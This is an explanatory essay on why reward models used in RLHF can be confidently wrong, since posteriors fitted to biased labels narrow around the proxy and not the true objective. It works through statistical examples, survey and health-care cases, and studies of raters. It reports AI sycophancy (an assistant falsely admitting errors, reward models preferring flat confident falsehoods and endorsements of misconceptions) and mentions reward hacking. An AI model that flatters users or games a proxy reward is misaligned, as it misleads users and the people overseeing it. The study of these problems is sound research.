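# Uncertainty about a proxy and uncertainty about the true objective

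## What is a learned reward model uncertain about?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to the output of another AI system, usually a language model. Developers fit it to labels, which are ratings or choices made by people or by another AI model in their place, and then train the language model to produce outputs with high scores. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method is practical because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

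Because labels are scarce and people disagree, many researchers now build reward models that give an uncertainty estimate with each score. That estimate could be about what labelers would say about an answer or about whether the answer is any good, and the difference matters whenever labelers share a mistake.

### Raters and confident answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) documented one such mistake. Five language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions, with hidden prompts that set the tone: assertive and authoritative in one condition, cautious and unsure in another. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, a separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked a sample for errors themselves. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 2.2% of the assertive answers, while the researchers found them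 in 24.6%. For the cautious answers, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%.

The percentages come from a check of 300 answers spread over five styles, so each is based on a few dozen answers. That is enough to establish that crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive text, but it is weaker evidence that assertive answers contained more errors than cautious ones. Quality ratings also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), though good answers may just seem more assertive to readers.

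Reward models learn to penalize expressed doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave an open reward model questions about capital cities and varied the opening words of the replies. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones ("I'm 100% certain") 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. They found that the human feedback behind the model showed a dislike of expressed doubt but no preference for emphatic certainty. In a separate experiment, readers relied on plain statements about as often as on emphatic ones, so a plain statement is enough to convey confidence.

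Newer reward models have the same problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including the one Zhou and colleagues used and several near the top of a public leaderboard. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with a hedge. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) got a similar result by attaching different confidence ratings to identical answers. A stated confidence of 7 to 10 consistently earned more reward than one of 0 to 3, even on answers that the original labels had marked as the worse of a pair.

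### True objective, proxy and label bias

Let x stand for an answer together with the prompt it responds to. The true objective, V(x), is the value of that answer by the standard the designers or users actually care about, whether or not anyone has measured it. The labeler is whoever or whatever supplies the labels: a person, a crowd, a model, a historical record. The proxy, L(x), is the average label that labeler would give to x. A single label then breaks down as

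label = V(x) + b(x) + noise, with L(x) = V(x) + b(x).

The noise is the random scatter of individual labels around L. It averages out over many labels, but the label bias b(x) does not. Hosking and colleagues measured a b of about −22 percentage points for assertive answers and about −5 for cautious ones, if V is the true rate of factual errors and their own checks count as the truth.

The bias b causes harm because it varies between answers. If raters overrated every answer by the same half point, the ranking of answers would not change, and a system trained on the scores would learn the same behavior. If the bias grows with an answer's assertiveness, training rewards the system for being assertive.

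V is harder to define when the goal is broader than factual accuracy. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people stated how much they cared about seven qualities of an AI's answers and then rated 29,347 answers on a 100-point scale. Length, which the survey had not asked about, correlated most strongly with the ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more points. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with 2.14 fewer. This doesn't prove that the ratings are biased, since a longer answer may be a better one, and participants did perceive longer answers as more factual and informative. But L evidently contains things that people leave out when they describe what they want, so estimating b requires deciding whether V is what people describe or what their ratings reflect.

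### From labels to a posterior

Bayesian statistics treats an unknown quantity as a probability distribution and revises the distribution as data arrive. Take one assertive answer that nobody has rated. Similar answers have averaged about 3 out of 5, give or take a point, so a reasonable starting distribution for L centers on 3 with a standard deviation of 1. This is the prior. Four raters now give the answer 4, 5, 4 and 5. The likelihood is the probability of those ratings under each candidate value of L; it is tiny if L is 1 and much larger if L is 4.5. Bayes' rule multiplies the two,

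p(L | ratings) ∝ p(ratings | L) × p(L),

and the result, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, is the posterior. If individual ratings scatter around L in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the posterior here is a bell curve centered on 4.2 with a variance of 0.2, or a standard deviation of about 0.45. That posterior variance is the number people usually read as "how unsure the model is".

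Suppose the answer also contains a false claim, and a careful checker would have given it a 2. The calculation doesn't change, because it doesn't include V.

A reward model extends this from one answer to all possible answers. It converts the text into a long list of numerical features and computes a score r(x) from them, so labels on some answers affect the scores of others. When the labels are ratings, the model can be trained by ordinary regression, which adjusts its parameters to bring its scores as close as possible to the ratings. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) does this for separate attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. In another variant, the model outputs a mean and a spread for each attribute, and training maximizes the probability it assigns to the observed ratings.

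More often the labels are comparisons. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that positions change and the user should check, and the rater preferred that reply. (Hedges do not always lose.) To turn such choices into scores, nearly everyone uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

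P(labeler prefers x₁ to x₂) = σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all labeled pairs. Adding 10 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so comparisons can identify only the differences between scores, where "identify" means to determine given unlimited data of that kind. For comparisons, L is therefore the set of scores that reproduces how often labelers pick one answer over another.

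Calculating a full posterior over the parameters of a large neural network takes too much computation, so researchers approximate it. The most common method is to train an ensemble of reward models on the same task from different random starting points, sometimes on different resamplings of the data, and measure how much their scores differ. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing such methods, uses the mean of the members' scores as the reward and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. Training on plentiful labels should push all the members toward the same score, so their scores should differ more where labels are missing.

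### Scatter, ignorance of the proxy, and the gap

For the assertive answer above, there are three different things not to know:

- how much individual ratings of it scatter;
- what its average rating L would be, if enough people rated it;
- how far that average lies from its true value V.

Scatter is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data. In the example, its variance is 1. Raters differ in taste and attention, so collecting more ratings will not reduce the scatter.

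Ignorance of L is epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from lack of knowledge and that more information can reduce. It has a variance of 0.2 after four ratings, and a fifth would lower it. The two add up neatly. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, give the standard decomposition for a predicted label ŷ and model parameters θ:

Var(ŷ | x) = E_θ[Var(ŷ | x, θ)] + Var_θ(E[ŷ | x, θ]).

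The first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the last is the epistemic part. For the next rating of the assertive answer, they add up to 1 + 0.2 = 1.2.

The gap between L and V contributes nothing to that 1.2. In the example, the gap is more than two points, several times the posterior standard deviation, but a forecaster who only wants to predict the next rating does not need to know it. Ignorance of the gap is still epistemic in the ordinary sense, since someone could look up the false claim, but another rating from the same crowd would not reduce it.

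### What "uncertainty about the reward" refers to

Papers on reward models use this phrase for both ignorance of L and ignorance of V, often without distinguishing them. *RewardUQ*, which is otherwise explicit, describes its intervals as quantifying "epistemic uncertainty about the true underlying reward". Its main training set consists of some 62,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-generated feedback, and its evaluation counts a score as correct when it agrees with the preference label in another dataset. This usage is defensible within the Bradley-Terry model, where the "true reward" is whatever r generated the choices. But that r is L, and it ranks confident errors highly if labelers choose them.

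One method tested in *RewardUQ* computes uncertainties that don't depend on which answer won each training pair. It keeps the answer's features z fixed, puts a Gaussian prior on the weights that turn features into a score, and computes the uncertainty as √(zᵀH⁻¹z). The matrix H is a constant from the prior plus the sum, over all training pairs, of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ, where z⁺ belongs to the winner and z⁻ to the loser. Swapping the winner and loser in every pair changes the sign of each difference but leaves each product, and therefore H, the same. A reward model trained on the reversed labels would rank every pair of answers in the opposite order but output the same uncertainties.

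Other papers define the term in ways that can leave out label bias. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) divides reward uncertainty into an aleatoric part, from inconsistent labeling, and an epistemic part, from inputs unlike the training data. Its experiments simulate the aleatoric part by reversing preference pairs in the training data and the epistemic part with unfamiliar test sets. If labelers consistently misjudge a familiar kind of answer, the resulting error belongs to neither part. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes uncertainty about the "true" reward function and represents it as a distribution over reward functions, which in one experiment is an ensemble of noisy judges. That distribution can include V if some of the judges are right, but not if they all reward the same flaw.

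In a critique of the field, Jiménez and colleagues argue that the usual estimates of epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete because they omit bias, and they list five sources of epistemic uncertainty. They use "bias" to mean the distance between the model's average prediction and the process that generates the labels. They treat that process as the ground truth, so none of the five sources covers errors in the labels themselves.

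*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) separately defines a true reward, a proxy reward and the gap between them. It then assumes that the expected size of the gap is bounded by an increasing function of two measurable quantities, disagreement within an ensemble and disagreement among annotators. Most work that treats reward uncertainty as a guard against a wrong objective needs something like this assumption, and Singha deserves credit for stating it explicitly, as a numbered equation. The assertive answers are hard to reconcile with it. Crowdworkers seldom flagged an error in them, which suggests that they seldom disagreed, yet the gap between their verdict and the authors' was about four times as wide as for the cautious answers.

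A posterior fitted to labels measures uncertainty about what the labeler would say. It narrows wherever labels are plentiful, even if they are all wrong in the same direction. Uncertainty about the true objective V also depends on how the labels relate to V, which we cannot learn from the labels alone.

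## Why does the posterior become narrow around a wrong value?

The arithmetic for a single answer shows why. Suppose the answer's true value V is 2 on an open-ended scale. Labelers overrate it by b = 1.5, so their labels average L = 3.5, with a standard deviation of σ = 2. An analyst knows σ but neither V nor b and, like most people who fit models to labels, treats each label as the true value plus random noise.

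### One answer, many labels

The analyst starts from a loose prior, a bell curve centered on 0 with a variance of 25, or N(0, 25) for short. When the prior and the noise are both bell curves, Bayes' rule comes down to adding precisions, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. The prior contributes 1/25 and each label contributes 1/4. After n labels y₁, …, yₙ,

posterior variance = 1 / (1/25 + n/4),

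posterior mean = posterior variance × (y₁ + … + yₙ) / 4.

The labels average 3.5, so the posterior mean is on average 3.5 × (n/4) / (1/25 + n/4).

| Labels | Posterior standard deviation | Expected posterior mean | Distance from V, in posterior standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 3.37 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 3.49 | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 3.50 | 75 |

Bias in the labels shifts the posterior mean but doesn't affect the variance, which depends only on the prior, the noise and the number of labels. Once there are enough labels that the prior has little influence, the error is about b and the posterior standard deviation is about σ/√n. Their ratio, shown in the last column, is therefore roughly b√n/σ, or 0.75√n. Collecting 100 times as many labels makes this ratio ten times as large.

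With four labels, the posterior is still a fair guide to V. A 95% interval (the posterior mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations) contains V about 72% of the time. With 100 labels, it contains V less than once in ten million tries. But it contains L about 95% of the time regardless of the number of labels, so it is correct as a statement about what labelers would say.

A better prior only delays the problem. Suppose the analyst had started from a bell curve centered on 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. That prior carries as much weight as 16 labels, but 100 biased labels would still move the posterior mean to about 3.29. Estimating σ from the data doesn't help either, because adding 1.5 to every label leaves their scatter unchanged.

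### Answers that nobody has labeled

A reward model also has to score new answers, so labels on one answer must affect the scores of others. The simplest probabilistic model that does this is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs jointly follow a bell curve. A covariance function k(x, x′) determines how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. With a common choice of k, the correlation falls smoothly as the inputs get farther apart. The rate is set by a length-scale, which is roughly how far apart two inputs must be before their values can differ much.

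The chapter *Regression* in Rasmussen and Williams's textbook on Gaussian processes derives the prediction at a new input x from a list of labels y:

posterior mean = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y,

posterior variance = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k.

Here K holds the prior covariances among the labeled inputs, k holds those between x and the labeled inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The labels y appear only in the formula for the mean, so the variance depends only on the inputs, as the chapter notes. Replacing y with V + b + noise adds the term kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹b to the mean, where b now lists the bias at each labeled input. The posterior mean therefore contains a smoothed copy of the bias, while the variance is the same as it would be with perfect labels.

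The posterior is narrowest where the bias shifts its mean the most. If the 100 labels from the earlier example are all on one input and the prior variance is still 25, the posterior standard deviation at that input is 0.20 and the bias adds 1.5 to the mean. One length-scale away, the standard deviation is 3.98 and the bias adds 0.91. Three length-scales away, the standard deviation is back to its prior value of 5 and the bias adds 0.02.

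This argument assumes that the length-scale, the prior variance and the noise level are fixed in advance. In practice, people often tune these hyperparameters to the labels, and then the labels do affect the error bars. *Regression* gives an example with data generated at a length-scale of 1 and a noise level of 0.1. Forcing the length-scale up to 3 and refitting the rest raised the estimated noise to 0.89, because the model could explain the bumps in the data only as noise. Erratic labels can therefore widen the error bars. But if a bias grows steadily with some feature of the answer, the model will treat it as part of the function rather than as noise.

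Few reward models are Gaussian processes, but Bayesian linear regression on fixed features is a special case of a Gaussian process. The uncertainty formula √(zᵀH⁻¹z) tested in *RewardUQ* has the same structure, so reversing every preference in the training data leaves it unchanged.

### What comparisons cancel

Comparing answers instead of rating them removes part of the bias. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeler's choice between two answers depends on

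L(x₁) − L(x₂) = V(x₁) − V(x₂) + b(x₁) − b(x₂).

If labelers overrate both answers by the same amount, the bias cancels. If the bias depends on length, for example, it cancels only when the two answers are equally long.

Suppose that labelers give an answer 0.4 extra points for every 100 words, and that a short answer is truly 0.5 points better than one 200 words longer. Unbiased labelers would pick the short answer 62% of the time. The bias adds 0.8 points to the long answer, so actual labelers pick the short one only 43% of the time, and the estimated difference converges to −0.3 instead of +0.5. After 1,000 such comparisons and with a weak prior, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.064. The posterior then puts almost all of its probability on the worse answer being better, and the estimate is more than 12 standard deviations from the true difference.

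The variance depends somewhat on the labels here. Each comparison adds a precision of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that labelers pick the first answer, so evenly split choices give more information about the size of the difference. In this example, the bias moves the split closer to even and raises the precision per comparison from 0.235 to 0.244, which makes the posterior slightly narrower than it would be with unbiased labelers.

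Developers could show labelers only pairs of equally long answers. That would keep the length bias out of the choices, but it would also leave no data on whether longer answers are better. In a model with length as a feature, the posterior for the weight on length would correctly stay as wide as the prior.

### Concentration when the model is wrong

None of this depends on bell curves. In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) studied what happens to a posterior after many observations if no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the process that generated them. Statisticians call this misspecification. The answer involves a measure of how badly a model describes the data. Let P₀ be the process that actually generates the labels and P_θ the distribution that the model gives them when its parameter is θ. The Kullback-Leibler divergence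 is

K(P₀, P_θ) = E₀[log p₀(y) − log p_θ(y)],

where the average runs over labels drawn from P₀. It is zero if the two distributions match, and it grows as the model gives lower probability to labels that actually occur.

Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods, so each new label adds log p_θ₁(y) − log p_θ₂(y) to the log posterior odds of one candidate value, θ₁, over another, θ₂. On average, this adds K(P₀, P_θ₂) − K(P₀, P_θ₁). If θ₁ has the smaller divergence K from the data distribution P₀, the odds in its favor grow exponentially with the number of labels. In the example with V = 2, the divergence is (θ − 3.5)²/8, which is 0.28 at the true value and zero at 3.5. After 100 labels, the posterior odds of 3.5 over the true value are typically more than a trillion to one.

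Berk showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set of parameter values that may contain more than one point, and that it need not converge within that set. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the theory to very flexible models. They proved that the posterior concentrates near the distribution with the smallest divergence from the data, provided that the prior puts enough probability close to it and the model isn't too complex. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2015), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, gave a simpler proof, along with examples in which prior probability near the best distribution is not enough. Bochkina (2022), in the review *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, notes that if mixtures of the model's distributions can fall outside the model,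 the posterior may spread over several members whose mixture fits better than any one of them. Neural reward models don't obviously satisfy the conditions, so the theorem can guide expectations about them but doesn't guarantee that their posteriors will concentrate this way.

Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a model that assumes bell-shaped errors can still recover the right regression function when the errors have another shape, so getting the shape of the noise wrong is often harmless. But the regression function is the average label at each input, which is L, so it includes any nonzero average error in the labels.

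Misspecification can also make the posterior too narrow, so that it understates the uncertainty about L. If labels scatter with a standard deviation of 4 and the model assumes 2, a nominal 95% interval based on many labels contains L only about 67% of the time. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, note that the true coverage can be arbitrarily far below the nominal figure. They compare methods that raise the likelihood to a power η, usually below 1, which gives each observation less weight and widens the posterior. In the example above, η = 1/4 gives the correct width.

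The same adjustment works poorly against label bias. The methods that Wu and Martin compare target the parameter value with the smallest divergence, which is 3.5 in the main example, and changing η doesn't move that value. With 10,000 labels, the analyst would need an η of about 0.00016 to make the posterior standard deviation as large as the bias. The analyst couldn't work out that number from the labels, because choosing it requires knowing b.

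### Poor fit and biased labels

In the main example, the analyst's model reproduces the distribution of the labels exactly when θ = 3.5. The analyst's mistake is to interpret θ as V. Bochkina observes that work on misspecification usually assumes that the parameter with the smallest divergence is the one of interest, although the two can differ.

This failure is easy to confuse with a poor fit, but a poor fit leaves visible evidence. Jiménez and colleagues built an artificial example in which the true curve oscillates rapidly on the left, where the labels have almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where they are noisy. They trained an ensemble of neural networks that each output a mean and a noise level. On the left, the networks missed the true curve but agreed with one another, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low. The misses instead inflated the estimate of aleatoric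 uncertainty, as if the labels there were noisy.

An ensemble like this is overconfident even about L, but comparing its predictions with fresh labels would show that its errors are far larger than the differences between repeated labels. Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. They also trained ten networks on each of 20 datasets drawn from the same source, and found that an ensemble trained on a single dataset understates how much its predictions would vary with different data.

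*Can we trust our models* (2026) disputes part of their conclusion. It presents a theorem that the spread of a model's predictions cannot encode bias if the model's epistemic uncertainty is calibrated. It argues that such a model can be trusted locally, where the calibration holds. The dispute is about how well a model matches the labels, not errors in the labels.

A model that fits biased labels perfectly passes every check that uses labels from the same source. If it gives answer x a score of r(x), its expected squared error on a fresh label is

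E[(label − r(x))²] = (r(x) − L(x))² + σ².

This is smallest when r(x) equals L(x). In the example, a model that scores the answer 3.5 has an expected squared error of 4, all of it from noise. A model that scores it 2, the true value, has an error of 6.25. A developer who chose between them by held-out accuracy would discard the model that gives the true value.

Checking calibration against new labels also favors the model that is wrong about V. A 95% prediction interval for the next label, centered on 3.5, contains 95% of new labels. An interval of the same width centered on 2 contains only 88%, so the model that is right about V looks overconfident. In the example of the long and short answers, a model that used the true values would predict that labelers pick the short one 62% of the time, but a test set would show them picking it 43% of the time.

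A more flexible model is the usual remedy for a poor fit, but if the labels are biased, it can also reproduce the bias more exactly. For example, a reward model can learn to reward length directly only if it can represent length. Adding a separate term for the bias b does not by itself fix this, because the labels determine only the sum V + b.

### Vaccination surveys and the big data paradox

Measuring such an error in a real dataset requires knowing the true value. There was an unusually good chance to do this in early 2021, when three surveys of American adults covered COVID-19 vaccination while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of doses given. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared the surveys with the CDC counts in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*.

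The largest survey, run by the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University with Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. By mid-May it overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey had about 75,000 responses per wave and was 14 points too high. The Axios–Ipsos poll had about 1,000 and was 4.2 points too high, and its 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The CDC counts also have errors, but even allowing for 5% imprecision, the Facebook survey was at least 14 points too high.

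Conventional formulas give the Facebook survey a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so its estimate was roughly 150 standard errors from the truth, twice as many as in the example with 10,000 labels. Bradley and colleagues call this the "big data paradox" ("the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves"), which one of them, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, named in 2018.

Their analysis uses an exact decomposition of the error:

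survey average − true average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ_Y.

N is the size of the population, n is the number of respondents, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of vaccination status in the population (about 0.5 when half of it is vaccinated). The remaining factor, ρ, is the data defect correlation, which is the correlation across the entire population between being vaccinated and responding to the survey. With 255 million adults and 250,000 respondents, the square root is about 32, so a correlation of about 0.01 produces a 17-point error. In a simple random sample, ρ would typically be around 1/√N, or 0.00006.

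The decomposition also gives a bias-adjusted effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error. Ignoring survey weights, it is

n_eff = n/(N − n) × 1/ρ²,

which comes to about 9 for these figures. Bradley and colleagues put it below 10 for the Facebook survey in April 2021, a reduction of 99.99% from the actual sample. The same idea applies to the labeled answer. With b = 1.5 and σ = 2, the average of 10,000 biased labels is about as accurate as the average of 1.8 unbiased ones.

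The vaccination bias arose because vaccinated people were more likely to be in the sample, not because the labels were wrong. As far as anyone knows, most people who said they had received a vaccine had received one. The Facebook survey recruited from the site's active users and did not adjust for education or race. In late March, people with no more than a high school education made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of American adults, and they were less likely to be vaccinated than people with degrees. The missing adjustments explain only part of the error, because Household Pulse did adjust for education and race and was still more than ten points off. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political partisanship and rural residence may also have contributed.

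Axios–Ipsos recruited its panel by postal address, gave tablets and internet access to people who lacked them, and weighted some waves by party. Its advantage came from careful recruitment, not from its small size. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys in the analysis missed the CDC figure.

In *Big data, big problems* (2021), Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, who helped design and run the Facebook survey, responded to a preprint of the analysis. They accept that their survey overestimated vaccination but object that the decomposition cannot separate selection from misreporting. If an intimidating interviewer visited a perfectly random sample and everyone claimed to be vaccinated, the formula would yield a large ρ even though the sample had no selection bias. They also point out that the surveys worded the question differently. The Facebook survey asked people directly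 whether they had had a vaccination, while Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one option. The Axios–Ipsos wording may have made it easier to admit to being unvaccinated. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge in their methods section that their ρ includes measurement error too. Selection is still the better-supported explanation, given the visible gaps in the sample, but the data do not rule out some misreporting.

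The preprint put the Facebook survey's effective sample size at 20, but Reinhart and Tibshirani argue that this figure applies only to the national estimate. They designed the survey to track trends and compare places, and a random sample of 20 people cannot rank 50 states. On March 27, close to the survey's worst date for this purpose, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as well as the survey did. By summer it would have needed 15,000 to 20,000. A bias that raises every state's figure in the same proportion does not change their order, and the same cancellation occurs when labelers compare two answers.

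Trends are less well protected from bias. Reinhart and Tibshirani use a simple model in which half of the population is half as likely as the other half to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to respond to a survey. The survey average is then always 1.2 times the true rate, so it is 12% when the true rate is 10% and 60% when the true rate is 50%. The bias grows from 2 points to 10 even though nobody's willingness to respond has changed. The errors in the real surveys also grew, from only a few points in January, so both large surveys overestimated how fast vaccination was rising as well as the vaccination rate itself.

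In the Harvard Gazette's *2 early vaccination surveys worse than worthless thanks to ‘big data paradox’*, Meng describes an earlier meeting at which a census official asked a group of statisticians to choose between a sample they knew to be representative, covering 5% of the population, and tax records that covered 80% but might not be representative. They chose the 5% sample, even when the official raised the tax records' coverage to 90%.

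Comparing the two large surveys with each other would not have revealed the problem either, because their rankings of the states were more similar to each other than to the ranking from the CDC's count of doses. In figures that Reinhart and Tibshirani quote from the preprint, the surveys' rankings for March 2021 had a correlation of 0.49 with each other, but only 0.21 and 0.26 with the CDC's. The states' true rates were still close together then, which makes any ranking difficult.

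## Do real labels depart systematically from what was wanted?

The large vaccination surveys went wrong mostly because of who answered them. Labels can also accurately record the wrong thing, as Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

American health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one that used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the next. Here V is the patient's need for care,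 and L is expected cost.

They obtained the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, which automatically put patients forward for its program if they scored above the 97th percentile. They then compared what happened to Black and White patients with similar scores.

| Outcome at a similar risk score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
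| Cost the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The scores were well calibrated for cost, with differences of only 3 to 4% between Black and White patients. But at the program's threshold, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions. Someone who tested the software against cost, the outcome it was built to predict, would have found almost nothing wrong.

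The two results fit together because Black patients generated $1,801 less in annual costs than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. This is the difference in b between the groups, in dollars. The gap was still $1,144 when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant instead of just their number. They point to earlier research on barriers to care that affect even insured people, such as transport and work, and on Black patients' lower trust in the health care system.

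Training new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only what the models predicted, showed how much the choice of label mattered. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7% when the label was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. This difference was hard to see from overall accuracy. The cost model's highest-risk group accounted for 10.5% of all the chronic conditions, against 14.8% for the model trained to predict them, so cost looked like a reasonable proxy.

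The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data, which covered 3.7 million patients, about 75 times as many as the hospital's, and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with an index of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the record. Patients who see doctors less often may therefore be sicker than their counts suggest. Laboratory results and vital signs are less affected by this problem, and they also showed Black patients to be sicker at a given score, with higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes. Obermeyer and colleagues grant that predicting cost was a reasonable choice if the program's aim was partly to save money,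 so the size of b depends on what the health system wanted.

### Errors that averaging removes

Human ratings contain errors of several kinds, and only some of them survive when developers collect more labels. For a label from labeler j, the earlier formula becomes

label = V(x) + b(x) + qⱼ(x) + noise.

The new term, qⱼ(x), is that labeler's quirk: their typical rating of x minus the average across all labelers. For example, one labeler may dislike bullet points while another likes them. Quirks average to zero across all labelers by definition, so whatever most labelers have in common belongs to b.

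Suppose quirks have a standard deviation of 1 and noise has a standard deviation of about 1.73, which together give the standard deviation of 2 in the earlier example. With one label each from 100 people, the average has a standard error of 0.2. With 20 labels each from five people, the standard error is √(1/5 + 3/100), or 0.48, because there are only five quirks to average. An analyst who ignores who gave which label would calculate 0.2 in both cases. More labelers would reduce the standard error but not the bias of 1.5.

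Majority voting has the same limitation. It helps when most labelers are right, but it makes the wrong answer more likely to win when most of them are wrong.

### Do raters reward agreement?

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for instance by endorsing a user's mistaken belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. Those assistants are now obsolete, but the researchers also studied the human choices used to train such models, and that work remains more relevant.

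The study used 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a Bayesian logistic regression predicted the human choice from those features. The regression was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

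A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored answers that endorsed each misconception and answers that corrected it. The endorsement scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

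The 95% figure probably overstates the preference for agreement, because it compares corrections that gave no detail with endorsements that a preference model picked as the best of 4,096 candidates. The 45% figure is a fairer comparison, although it still concerns unusually persuasive falsehoods.

Sharma and colleagues also had five crowdworkers judge each pair without internet access. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Flattery cannot explain their choices, because they were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they found some of the false answers convincing.

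The newest measurement partly contradicts the idea that raters like agreement for its own sake. In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human choices and separated cases where the user's claim was valid from cases where it was not. An AI grader, which matched the majority verdict of three human graders on 92% of a test set, rated how strongly each answer agreed with the user. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

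| Dataset | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where agreement is appropriate, so that part belongs to V. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a reward model might still learn from those cases that agreement is good in general, and so favor agreeing with users who are wrong. This error would be a gap between the model's score and L, and more labels on responses to mistaken users could close it.

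Chatbot Arena, where users of an open website vote between answers from two models, is a more worrying case. When those users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, they favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. The gap was also larger in high-stakes conversations (16.3 points) than in low-stakes ones (7.8). In HH-RLHF, it was smaller at high stakes (2.9 points) than at low stakes (12.5).

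Community Alignment's labelers, who were recruited in five countries for a study of diverse values, slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to invalid moral claims. The three datasets differ in their prompts, models, instructions and labelers, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. But b evidently depends on how developers collect labels, so a developer can't look up a single bias for "human feedback" and subtract it.

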